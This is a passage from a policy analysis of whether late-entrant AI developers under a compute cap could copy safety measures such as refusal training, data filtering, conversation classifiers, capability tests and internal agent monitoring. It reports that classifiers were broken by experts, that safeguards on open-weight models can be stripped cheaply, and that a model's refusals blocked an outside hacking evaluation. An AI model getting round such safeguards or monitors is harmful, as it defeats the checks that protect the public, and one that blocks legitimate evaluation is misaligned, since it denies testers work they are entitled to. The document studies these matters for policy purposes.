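In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training harmed reasoning because the examples came from another model or a person, and training on them disturbed the way the target model reasoned. Training on such refusals cut a smaller model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first restated the examples in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after training on the original examples. A follower that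 only downloaded the data would therefore lose much more reasoning ability than one that also used the method in the later paper.

Ten examples were enough for the smaller model to start refusing harmful requests, which suggests that it could already recognise them. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that safety training for an 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on a single chip. By contrast, one public dataset has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, including harmless requests that only look sensitive, so that models don't learn to refuse too often. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) criticises the cost of training on so much data and proposes selecting a smaller, varied set.

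These methods are all fairly simple. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a more advanced one, which trains a model to keep its answer safe rather than to accept or reject the whole request. The paper compares two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training, and OpenAI used the new method for GPT-5 Thinking. A late entrant could adopt the idea from the paper, but would probably have to prepare its own training examples and decide what counts as a safe answer.

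### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Filtering removes documents about dangerous subjects before training, so the model never learns their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched for documents containing at least two words from a list of biological terms. This search took little compute and cleared more than 90% of documents. A small AI classifier then checked the rest, and the researchers removed those it labeled risky. They also tried removing every document the word search had flagged. Neither approach noticeably harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

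The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training compute also rises with the size of the model. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, filtering would take less than 0.1% as much compute as training.

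The researchers released their code, data and models, so a late entrant could copy nearly everything, but it would have to filter the data before training. A company that built its product on another developer's open weights would be using a model already trained on whatever that developer had left in the data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to defend software. Developers who worry that a model will deceive them have no obvious set of documents to remove.

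### Classifiers that screen conversations

Developers can also run a separate AI classifier alongside the main model to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's first version for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was expensive. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes that made the system cheaper and harder to defeat:

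- The classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some attacks look harmless when it sees only one of them.
- A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. In one version, only about a tenth of traffic reached the second stage.
- The cheap screening reuses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer.

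The extra computation required fell to about 1%, and the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single technique that made the protected model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected one.

A late entrant would save money here because it could start with the new design. If it spent $100 million a year running its models, Anthropic's first design would have added nearly $24 million to that bill, while the new one would add about $1 million.

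A follower would still have to adapt the system. Anthropic trained its own small models as classifiers, using artificial examples generated from a written list of rules. The follower would need a suitable small model, its own examples and people to test the result by attacking it. If testers cost $100 an hour (an invented figure), repeating the 1,700 hours of testing would cost $170,000. That isn't much for a company with a $100 million training budget, provided it can find good enough testers. An earlier version of the system had also withstood Anthropic's official testing programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

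### From open toolkits to tests of dangerous abilities

Much of the software for testing a model is free. Zhang and colleagues describe a toolkit from Shanghai AI Lab that lets a developer specify the model and the tests in a single file. The software then runs the tests, grades the answers and writes a report. It includes a specialised grading model already trained on 87,000 examples. A companion tool looks for the causes of a failure in the tested model's internal numbers, which earlier toolkits such as Inspect mostly didn't attempt.

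Running the tests can cost more than obtaining them. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports measured costs for software-engineering tests in which a model reads files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. One pass through a relatively cheap test costs several hundred dollars, and a more expensive test cost over $2,200 for one model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that these costs can exclude small academic groups, leaving more testing to private firms that share only some of their information.

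These are general tests, but tests of hacking ability also involve many steps and probably cost about as much. Running five $2,000 tests five times on each of ten versions of a model would cost $500,000. That is 0.05% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, but half the cost of a run at MIRI's proposed cap.

A test of dangerous abilities should measure the most a model can do, which is harder than recording what it does when asked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. If the tester allows ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Better tools or instructions could raise that figure further. When a model scores badly, an inexperienced team may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the test was poor.

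Safeguards can also obstruct safety testing. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tried to compare Claude Opus 4.7 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. The leading developers avoid this problem by testing versions without refusal training, but an outside tester or a regulator has to ask the developer for one.

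Late entrants would therefore have the access they needed but might lack the skill. Incumbents publish test results and general descriptions of their methods, but they withhold some details for fear of helping attackers, and those may be the details a new team needs most.

### Trials with people

A trial with human subjects can measure more directly how much a model would help a real person with a dangerous task, which even a thorough test of the model alone doesn't show. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary sources such as the internet, and compare how well they do on a harmless substitute for the task.

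The trial's design is simple to copy, but running it is expensive. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial needs about 400 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At a hypothetical $5,000 per volunteer for supervision, laboratory time and pay, that would cost $2 million. The trial could also take months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. The cost and delay help explain why even the leading companies seldom run a trial on each new model.

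A cap would make old results more useful. If a trial found that an incumbent's model gave novices little help, a late entrant with a model of about the same ability could partly rely on that result instead of running its own trial. It would have to check whether its model was unusually strong in biology, which a much cheaper test might reveal.

### Monitoring, security and the power to delay

Internal monitoring uses software, often including another AI model, to read the actions and written reasoning of AI agents working inside the company and alert staff to anything suspicious. The computing power it needs, about 20% in OpenAI's case, is proportional to the amount of work the agents do, so a small company wouldn't need a higher percentage than a large one.

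People have to check the monitor's alerts. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. A company with a tenth of the tasks would need only about two, but those two would have to recognise an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour among a hundred false alarms a day, and they might have no colleagues who had ever tried to do so.

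Security is harder for small companies to copy and pay for. It includes restricting access to the weights, checking staff, watching for intruders and limiting what can leave the building. General security standards are public, but a company can't publish its exact defences without helping thieves. A smaller training budget doesn't lower the cost either, because a spy agency can attack a start-up as skilfully as it would attack Google. A start-up could rent secure data centres from a larger company, which would protect the buildings and machines but not guard against careless or dishonest employees.

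The authority to delay a release is the easiest part to write down. A founder could copy another company's rule in an hour and name someone to apply it. The company bears the expense when that person delays a release. If a new model would earn $10 million a month, a two-month delay would cost $20 million. A rich incumbent could absorb that, but a start-up with little cash might not survive it.

### What engineers can't write down

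Several of these methods rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working with experienced colleagues and can't fully write down. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the need for such knowledge affected the spread of nuclear weapon safety. The United States had a reason to help even its enemies secure their weapons, since an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war.

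In the 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt devices such as coded locks, which stop anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. The early devices were so simple that the Americans could share them just by describing the idea. Soviet engineers could then design their own, and neither side had to show the other its weapons.

Later safety systems were too complex to copy from a description alone. They reached Russia only through regular contact between American and Russian engineers, and they never reached China or Pakistan. So a government that wants to share a safety technology might still fail if its engineers can't work with the other country's.

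Refusal training, data filtering and open toolkits resemble the simple locks, and software is even easier to pass on than a lock. A follower can copy working code exactly and try it the same day, while the Soviet engineers who received the idea of a lock still had to build one.

Safety tax research also shows that tacit knowledge about software can soon get written down. In early 2025, an engineer who trained a model on a copied set of refusals might not have known why it had become so bad at maths. Huang and colleagues measured the problem in March 2025 and guessed that examples closer to the model's own style might do less damage. Xie and colleagues published a remedy in February 2026. A late entrant in 2027 can read about it, although by then the incumbents will have learned other things they haven't published.

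The comparison with complex nuclear systems works better for testing and monitoring, because both rely on experience as well as tools. A team can download a hacking test without having learned from the problems that earlier tests missed. When an agent behaves strangely, experienced staff may be able to tell whether the test is faulty, the agent is trying to cheat, or something more serious is starting. Unlike Anthropic's founders, most late entrants would have to hire people with this experience or build it up slowly.

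Tacit knowledge should be a smaller obstacle to copying safety methods in AI than in nuclear weapons. Ding studied governments that guarded nuclear secrets, whereas AI researchers publish a great deal, meet at conferences and change jobs. A company can also often find failures in a software safeguard by attacking it repeatedly, which nobody can do with a live nuclear weapon. These advantages should be smaller between the United States and China, where political distrust restricts contact.

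The obstacle would also vary among late entrants. A new company in Canada could hire people from American laboratories. One in a country under American sanctions would find that harder, even if it had all the same papers. Total research transparency would give both companies more to read and some chance to experiment, but it wouldn't replace working beside an experienced tester. Researchers could measure the obstacle directly by giving a new team and an experienced one the same model and published instructions, then comparing how many dangerous abilities each found.

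### Why cheap entry makes safety relatively expensive

A cap would lower the cost of reaching the frontier without necessarily lowering the cost of safety. Suppose a proper testing programme costs $20 million, mostly for staff and facilities, however much the developer spent on training. The table compares this fixed cost with the cost of data filtering, which scales with training compute. For simplicity, the filtering column applies O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 0.83% to every budget.

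| Training budget | Data filtering | Testing programme | Testing as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $8.3 million | $20 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $830,000 | $20 million | 20% |
| $1 million | $8,300 | $20 million | 2,000% |

The cost of testing relative to training could rise quickly under a cap. If the cost of matching a $1 billion model fell as fast as Epoch AI's best guess implies, the same testing programme would go from 2% of the training cost to 30% after one year. After two years, training would cost $4.5 million and testing more than four times as much. A company would save far more by skipping the tests than by training its model a little more efficiently.

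Training is only part of a company's budget, so the table overstates how unaffordable testing would become. A company that trained a model for $4.5 million might still raise $200 million to sell it. Testing is more likely to be unaffordable for companies that can enter only because training is cheap, such as a small laboratory that plans to release its weights and has hardly any income.

Developers could lower the cost by sharing the work. Suppose $15 million of the programme goes on designing tests and $5 million on running them on a particular model. If eight developers split the design costs equally, each would pay $6.9 million in total, and for a company with a $100 million training budget, the cost of testing would fall from 20% of that budget to 7%. Incumbents could reduce the cost further by publishing full results for their own models at the capped level, so that an entrant could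 look for differences from those models instead of starting again.

Some Chinese developers already complain that they can't do enough testing, though they blame American restrictions on advanced chips rather than a global cap. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, where several people argued that the restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to cut corners.

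The argument is plausible, but the people making it wanted the United States to ease its restrictions, and the measured computing requirements only partly support it. Refusal training, filtering and the newest classifiers use so little computing power that a shortage can't explain leaving them out. A shortage could matter for monitoring with a 20% computing overhead, or for long tests repeated many times. It also makes engineers spend time adapting models to less capable Chinese chips, when they might otherwise have worked on safety.

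Extra chips might not go to safety work. Graylin found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations rather than as a research priority. A laboratory with that attitude would probably use the extra chips to improve its models unless a regulator demanded more tests.

Unlike a chip shortage, a compute cap would prevent a developer that had reached it from using spare chips for a larger training run. Testing would therefore compete with fewer other uses for those chips, though it would still compete with customer demand and research experiments.

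### Open weights undo many copied safeguards

A late entrant could copy every safeguard described here and still lose most of them by publishing its model's weights, because users could then alter the model and choose what other software to run with it. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

| Safeguard | After the developer releases the weights |
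|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Data filtering | Harder to undo, but still cheap in published experiments |
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring of customers | The developer can't see private use |
| Security against theft | The weights are already public |
| Tests and delay | Useful only before release |

In tests by the US government's CAISI, publicly known attacks never got GLM-5.2 to follow an outsider's instructions while it was working for someone else. CAISI judged it probably more robust against such attacks than other open-weight models, though less robust than the closed American models it tested. Z.ai, the developer, had evidently given the model some protection. But refusing dangerous requests from the user is a separate safeguard, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it.

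Better refusals would have helped mainly on Z.ai's own service. People who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are, as NIST (2026) notes in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes a more worrying case. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release only five months earlier. According to the committee, anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, far less than a late entrant would spend on training even under MIRI's low cap.

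Data filtering holds up best against tampering, because the user has to add knowledge to the model instead of uncovering what is already there. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, it withstood more than ten times as much tampering as safeguards added after training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing for someone with suitable data and the necessary skill.

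Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on specialised protein models, leaving out data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions. Undoing this took at most about $80 of computing power. Both the effect of filtering and the cost of reversing it grew with model size, so filtering might protect a frontier model better. But the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters, which is too small to tell how much better.

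A few dollars spent on refusal training can therefore provide real protection when a developer keeps its weights private, but very little against a determined user once the weights are public. A late entrant that plans to publish its weights has to decide whether the model is safe to release before it loses control of it. That makes tests of dangerous abilities and the authority to delay a release the most valuable things to copy from an incumbent, though they are also among the hardest to copy well.

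## Whether trailing developers take more risks

A late entrant that has copied an incumbent's tests and its rule for delaying releases can still ignore them when it is behind and would lose customers by waiting. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, and in 2026 two others published an experiment in which paid volunteers faced a similar one. Being behind gives a developer reasons to take risks. The strength of those reasons depends on how much it would lose by coming second and how likely it is to come first, and a cap would change both.

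### Adding teams to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Every team can choose how careful to be, unlike the follower in Gan's model, whose rate of safety learning is fixed in advance.

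If each team knows only its own capability and there are n teams, its best choice (up to the maximum of 1) is:

s = c / (en − e + 1)

Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks. With three teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.15. If five more teams join, both teams become less careful, and their safety levels fall to 0.20 and 0.07.

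The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for three incumbents and then for eight developers, again with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, a developer can make up for any capability gap by dropping all precautions. When μ is 10, doing so makes up for a gap of at most a tenth of the capability range.

| What each team knows | 3 teams, μ = 1 | 8 teams, μ = 1 | 3 teams, μ = 10 | 8 teams, μ = 10 |
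|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 78% | 7% | 18% |

The direction of these results is informative, though the chances of disaster aren't forecasts. Extra teams usually add danger, and they add a lot when cutting corners is an effective way to win. The exception is the middle row at high μ, where only weak teams take risks and eight teams are very unlikely to all be weak. That exception probably wouldn't help much under a cap, because the model draws every team's capability from the same range, whereas late entrants would mostly be teams that everyone knew to be behind.

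When teams know everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.2. A follower that narrows the gap can therefore make an incumbent take more risks, even if the follower never wins. Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its pledges.

### When a laggard gambles

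Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' race, which happens all at once, the race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) unfolds over time, so a laggard can wait and try to catch up. Two rival states each want to be first to use a new technology successfully, for instance an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, a state can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause an accident.

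Below level 3, the danger depends on how close a state works to the limit of its knowledge. A laggard at level 1 has only one version available, which is at that limit. If it reaches level 2, it can use an equally powerful version much more safely, or a more powerful one at the full risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for each side in a disaster, where e is always less than 1.

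In a simplified case with invented numbers, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it uses its crude version now, it has a 10% chance of disaster, a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing anyway. If the harm from a disaster is 1, from losing is e and from winning is 0, the expected harm is e for waiting and 0.1 + 0.6e for using the crude version. Using it is therefore better if losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If the crude version had only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, using it would be better only if losing were more than two-thirds as bad as a disaster.

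In the full model, the outcome depends on e multiplied by the chance that the laggard's crude version ends the race, through either victory or disaster. When the safer way of using the technology carries little risk, the crude way carries a moderate risk, and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast, there are three cases:

- If the product is very low, neither state uses the technology until it has mastered it, and there is no danger.
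- In a middle range, the laggard waits until it has caught up. Both states then use the safer version, so catching up raises the danger.
- If the product is high, the laggard gambles while it is still behind. Catching up then lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

Stafford and colleagues compare developers to runners near the finish of a race. Those far behind give up, while someone a little closer may see that cutting a corner is the only way left to win. If a laggard is willing to gamble, the leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

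The same pattern holds with three racers. At intermediate values, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. But the paper also warns that openness could turn harmless laggards into capable ones, and a cap would do the same to many late entrants.

Enmity between states is fairly easy to imagine. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. For a company, the nearest equivalent is how badly it would suffer from coming second. A well-funded laboratory in a friendly country might lose some sales, but a start-up that would go bankrupt has much more reason to gamble, even if it has nothing against its competitors.

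### What rivals know about each other

Both models treat a race as a contest over relative performance, but luck also matters. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. On its scale, where complete safety costs one point of performance, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which the slightest lead guarantees victory. Unless the leader in that race chooses complete safety, the second team's safety level is only (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team is half as careful as the leader.

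Learning a rival's capability can make developers more or less careful. If two developers learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, both may cut safety sharply. In Emery and colleagues' main example, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), likewise finds that shared knowledge of capabilities is less risky except in highly decisive races.

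The draft suggests that a race is more decisive when progress comes from scaling up known methods, and less so when nobody is sure which algorithms will work. By limiting scale, a cap should make races less decisive, which favours caution and openness. But it would also bring competitors closer, and openness is dangerous when competitors are close.

Competitors are tempted to rely on each other's precautions when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. If only the winner's carelessness can, each competitor bears the consequences of its own choice when it wins. In the simplest version of the model, where nobody knows anyone's capability, giving the winner's and loser's carelessness equal weight cuts both sides' safety effort by a quarter at an enmity of 0.5. Under a cap, trailing developers would have AI systems about as capable as the leaders', so their carelessness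 would matter nearly as much, and having many late entrants could therefore reduce safety effort.

### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

A cheap safety method makes caution more affordable but also makes a riskier product more attractive. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may already have happened in AI. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

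*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this effect. In an example with invented numbers, a developer can release a cautious version of a product or a stronger one, and an accident would cost it $2 billion. A new method then halves the risk of an accident with either version.

| | Cautious version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
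| Income without an accident | $100 million | $108 million |
| Risk before the new method | 1% | 1.5% |
| Average profit before | $80 million | $78 million |
| Risk after the new method | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Average profit after | $90 million | $93 million |

Before the method exists, the developer chooses the cautious version and accepts a 1% risk. Afterwards it switches to the stronger version, so the risk falls to 0.75%. The risk would have fallen to 0.5% if the developer had kept the cautious version, so the switch cancels half of the reduction. If the stronger version had earned $120 million and originally carried a 2.4% risk, the developer would still have switched, and the risk would have risen from 1% to 1.2%.

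Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, considers such a net increase highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Stafford and colleagues' model can also produce a net increase. In their example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back when its best version has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Reducing that chance from 18% to 16% would remove that restraint, and both sides would then use their most powerful versions at every stage of the race.

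This effect is smaller for careless developers. Suppose a start-up has only $500 million to lose in an accident. It would choose the stronger version even before the new method arrived, since its average profit would be $100.5 million, against $95 million for the cautious version. It would then have nothing stronger to switch to, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, so it would get the method's full safety benefit and its risk would fall from 1.5% to 0.75%. A cheap safety method might therefore do the most good at the least careful late entrants, if they adopt it, and somewhat less at developers that were already holding back.

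### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

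Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no setback.

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. On average, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

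The rules partly explain why even a maximum setback risk of 90% did little to deter Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe just once, at a setback risk of only 10%. That player would expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe in every round and sharing the prize.

After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, and each step ahead lowered them by about 26%. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore have a 57% chance one step behind and a 43% chance one step ahead.

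The evidence for an effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The analyses were exploratory, and the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first-round choice. The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The response to an opponent's choice was more robust and appeared in every version of the main analysis that included it.

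If companies behave like the participants, a rival's carelessness may matter more than a developer's place in the race, and incumbents could influence late entrants by being careful themselves. But companies may well behave differently, because the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had been careful. Every participant also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself added to the risks they took.

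### What a cap changes

In most of these models, the winner gains something that the others can't get later. A cap would remove much of that prize. A late entrant can't be first to the capped level, because the incumbents are already there, and it can't overtake them with a larger training run. In terms of Stafford and colleagues' model, losing would be less bad and more laggards would prefer to wait.

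The cap would also partly limit performance, because a developer that had reached it couldn't respond to a new safety method by training a bigger model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) provides a way to estimate the possible benefit of this limit. In its model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and the safety tax determines how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. Higher prices for computing power make identical developers in the model safer only if performance would otherwise outpace safety.

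Suppose a developer has a 1% risk of disaster, and its safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. With a fairly high safety tax (1.5 on the paper's scale), doubling the computing power for both would raise the risk to 1.2%. If a cap held performance fixed and the developer doubled only the computing power for safety, the risk would fall to 0.7%.

However, a compute cap wouldn't hold performance fixed, because algorithms would still improve. A developer could use spare chips to look for better training methods, and might rush to use them before rivals found them too. Research limits like MIRI's would restrict this competition, but they would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

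Developers would also compete on price. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs would seriously disadvantage a company selling much the same product as everyone else. Release dates would matter too, since customers choosing between similar AI models might take whichever arrived first. A cap could therefore make success depend less on winning the technological race and more on price and release dates. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, and suggests that whether trailing developers take more risks may depend as much on economics as on technology.

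Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a weaker developer can reduce safety when the safety tax is high, because competitors of similar ability are more tempted to cut corners. A cap would also narrow the gap, but without a subsidy. In their model, subsidising one developer so heavily that nobody can compete with it solves the problem, because that developer can then be very safe. But this would create the concentration of power that Plan A's designers want to avoid.

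Risk-taking also depends on how long developers expect the cap to last. Developers who think it is permanent have no later race to prepare for. But if a late entrant expects governments to lift the cap or fail to enforce it, it has reason to spend less on safety and invest in a strong position for the restart. Plan A is more exposed to this problem than a permanent cap because it includes a promise to resume development.

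A cap should make desperate gambles less attractive, but developers would still have ordinary reasons to skimp on testing and security. Such skimping would matter much more under a high cap than under a low one.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

If late entrants have reasons to take risks, incumbents could offer them something for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) bases this idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though protections such as alliances with nuclear powers also contributed.

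In the paper's model, a leader and a laggard are both trying to develop transformative AI, and neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Research can produce useful discoveries along the way but can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, the leader is sure to finish first, and only one side's research can cause accidents. If either breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

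Cash can be a less reliable incentive than shared knowledge. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might never accept. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. But Stafford and Trager find some cases where payments would work and sharing would not.

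The deal can fail because a laggard close behind may prefer to try to win, or because one far behind may not worry the leader enough to get an offer. In one of the paper's examples, both sides accept a deal only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses when it is one behind, and the leader refuses when the gap is three or more. If each ordinary discovery is very profitable, there may be no gap at which both sides would accept. Low stakes can also prevent a deal. When the paper lowers the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts at any gap but the leader never shares.

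That last result is a problem for a cap, because a cap would lower the stakes of finishing first. Incumbents might then have fewer selfish reasons to share their knowledge, though they would still want to avoid other people's accidents. An agreement would probably have to require sharing instead of relying on incumbents to volunteer.

The bargain would also need different terms, because Stafford and Trager's laggard gives up the race, while a late entrant under a cap may go as far as the incumbents. The entrant could promise to stay below the cap, complete agreed tests before each release and keep dangerous weights private. In return, incumbents could offer testing methods, safeguards and help from experienced staff. Their offer would become less useful as the entrant caught up, so the agreement would need some continuing benefit, such as new safety research or access to computing power,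 that the entrant would lose if it broke its promises.

Help can also advance activities it was not meant to support. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Incumbents would face a similar problem if they shared safety methods that also make models more capable.

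Secret research is the remaining difficulty. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive when the leader can't see what the laggard is doing, but only if the laggard wouldn't benefit from cheating, for example because transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. They expect hiring and purchases to reveal a large secret programme. Work on better algorithms needs fewer people and chips than a large training run, so foreign inspectors might miss it, and the late entrant's own government may be best placed to detect it.

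## Whether new host countries can build oversight in time

A government needs people who can find secret research and confirm that companies ran the safety tests they promised. How many depends on the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each large training run wherever it took place, so the host government would mainly have to find the runs and stop illegal ones. Plan A would leave each country to regulate its own companies while the others watched, which is much harder for a country that has never had a frontier developer.

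Regulatory capacity has five parts:

- legal power, meaning rules that developers must obey
- staff who understand the models, and a budget to pay them
- access to models before release, and computers to test them on
- enough independence to report bad news about a company the government likes
- enforcement, such as fines or the authority to stop a release

### What the established regulators have

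Among Western governments, the EU has the strongest legal powers over model developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For the most advanced models, the rules cover risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand documents, test a model itself with access to the source code, and order changes or even the model's withdrawal from the market.

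It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of its turnover. On paper, the penalties are therefore heaviest, relative to turnover, for small late entrants.

The US federal government has no comparable law. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access before release for classified tests, mainly of hacking ability. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The government can sometimes use laws written for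 other purposes. For example, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards.

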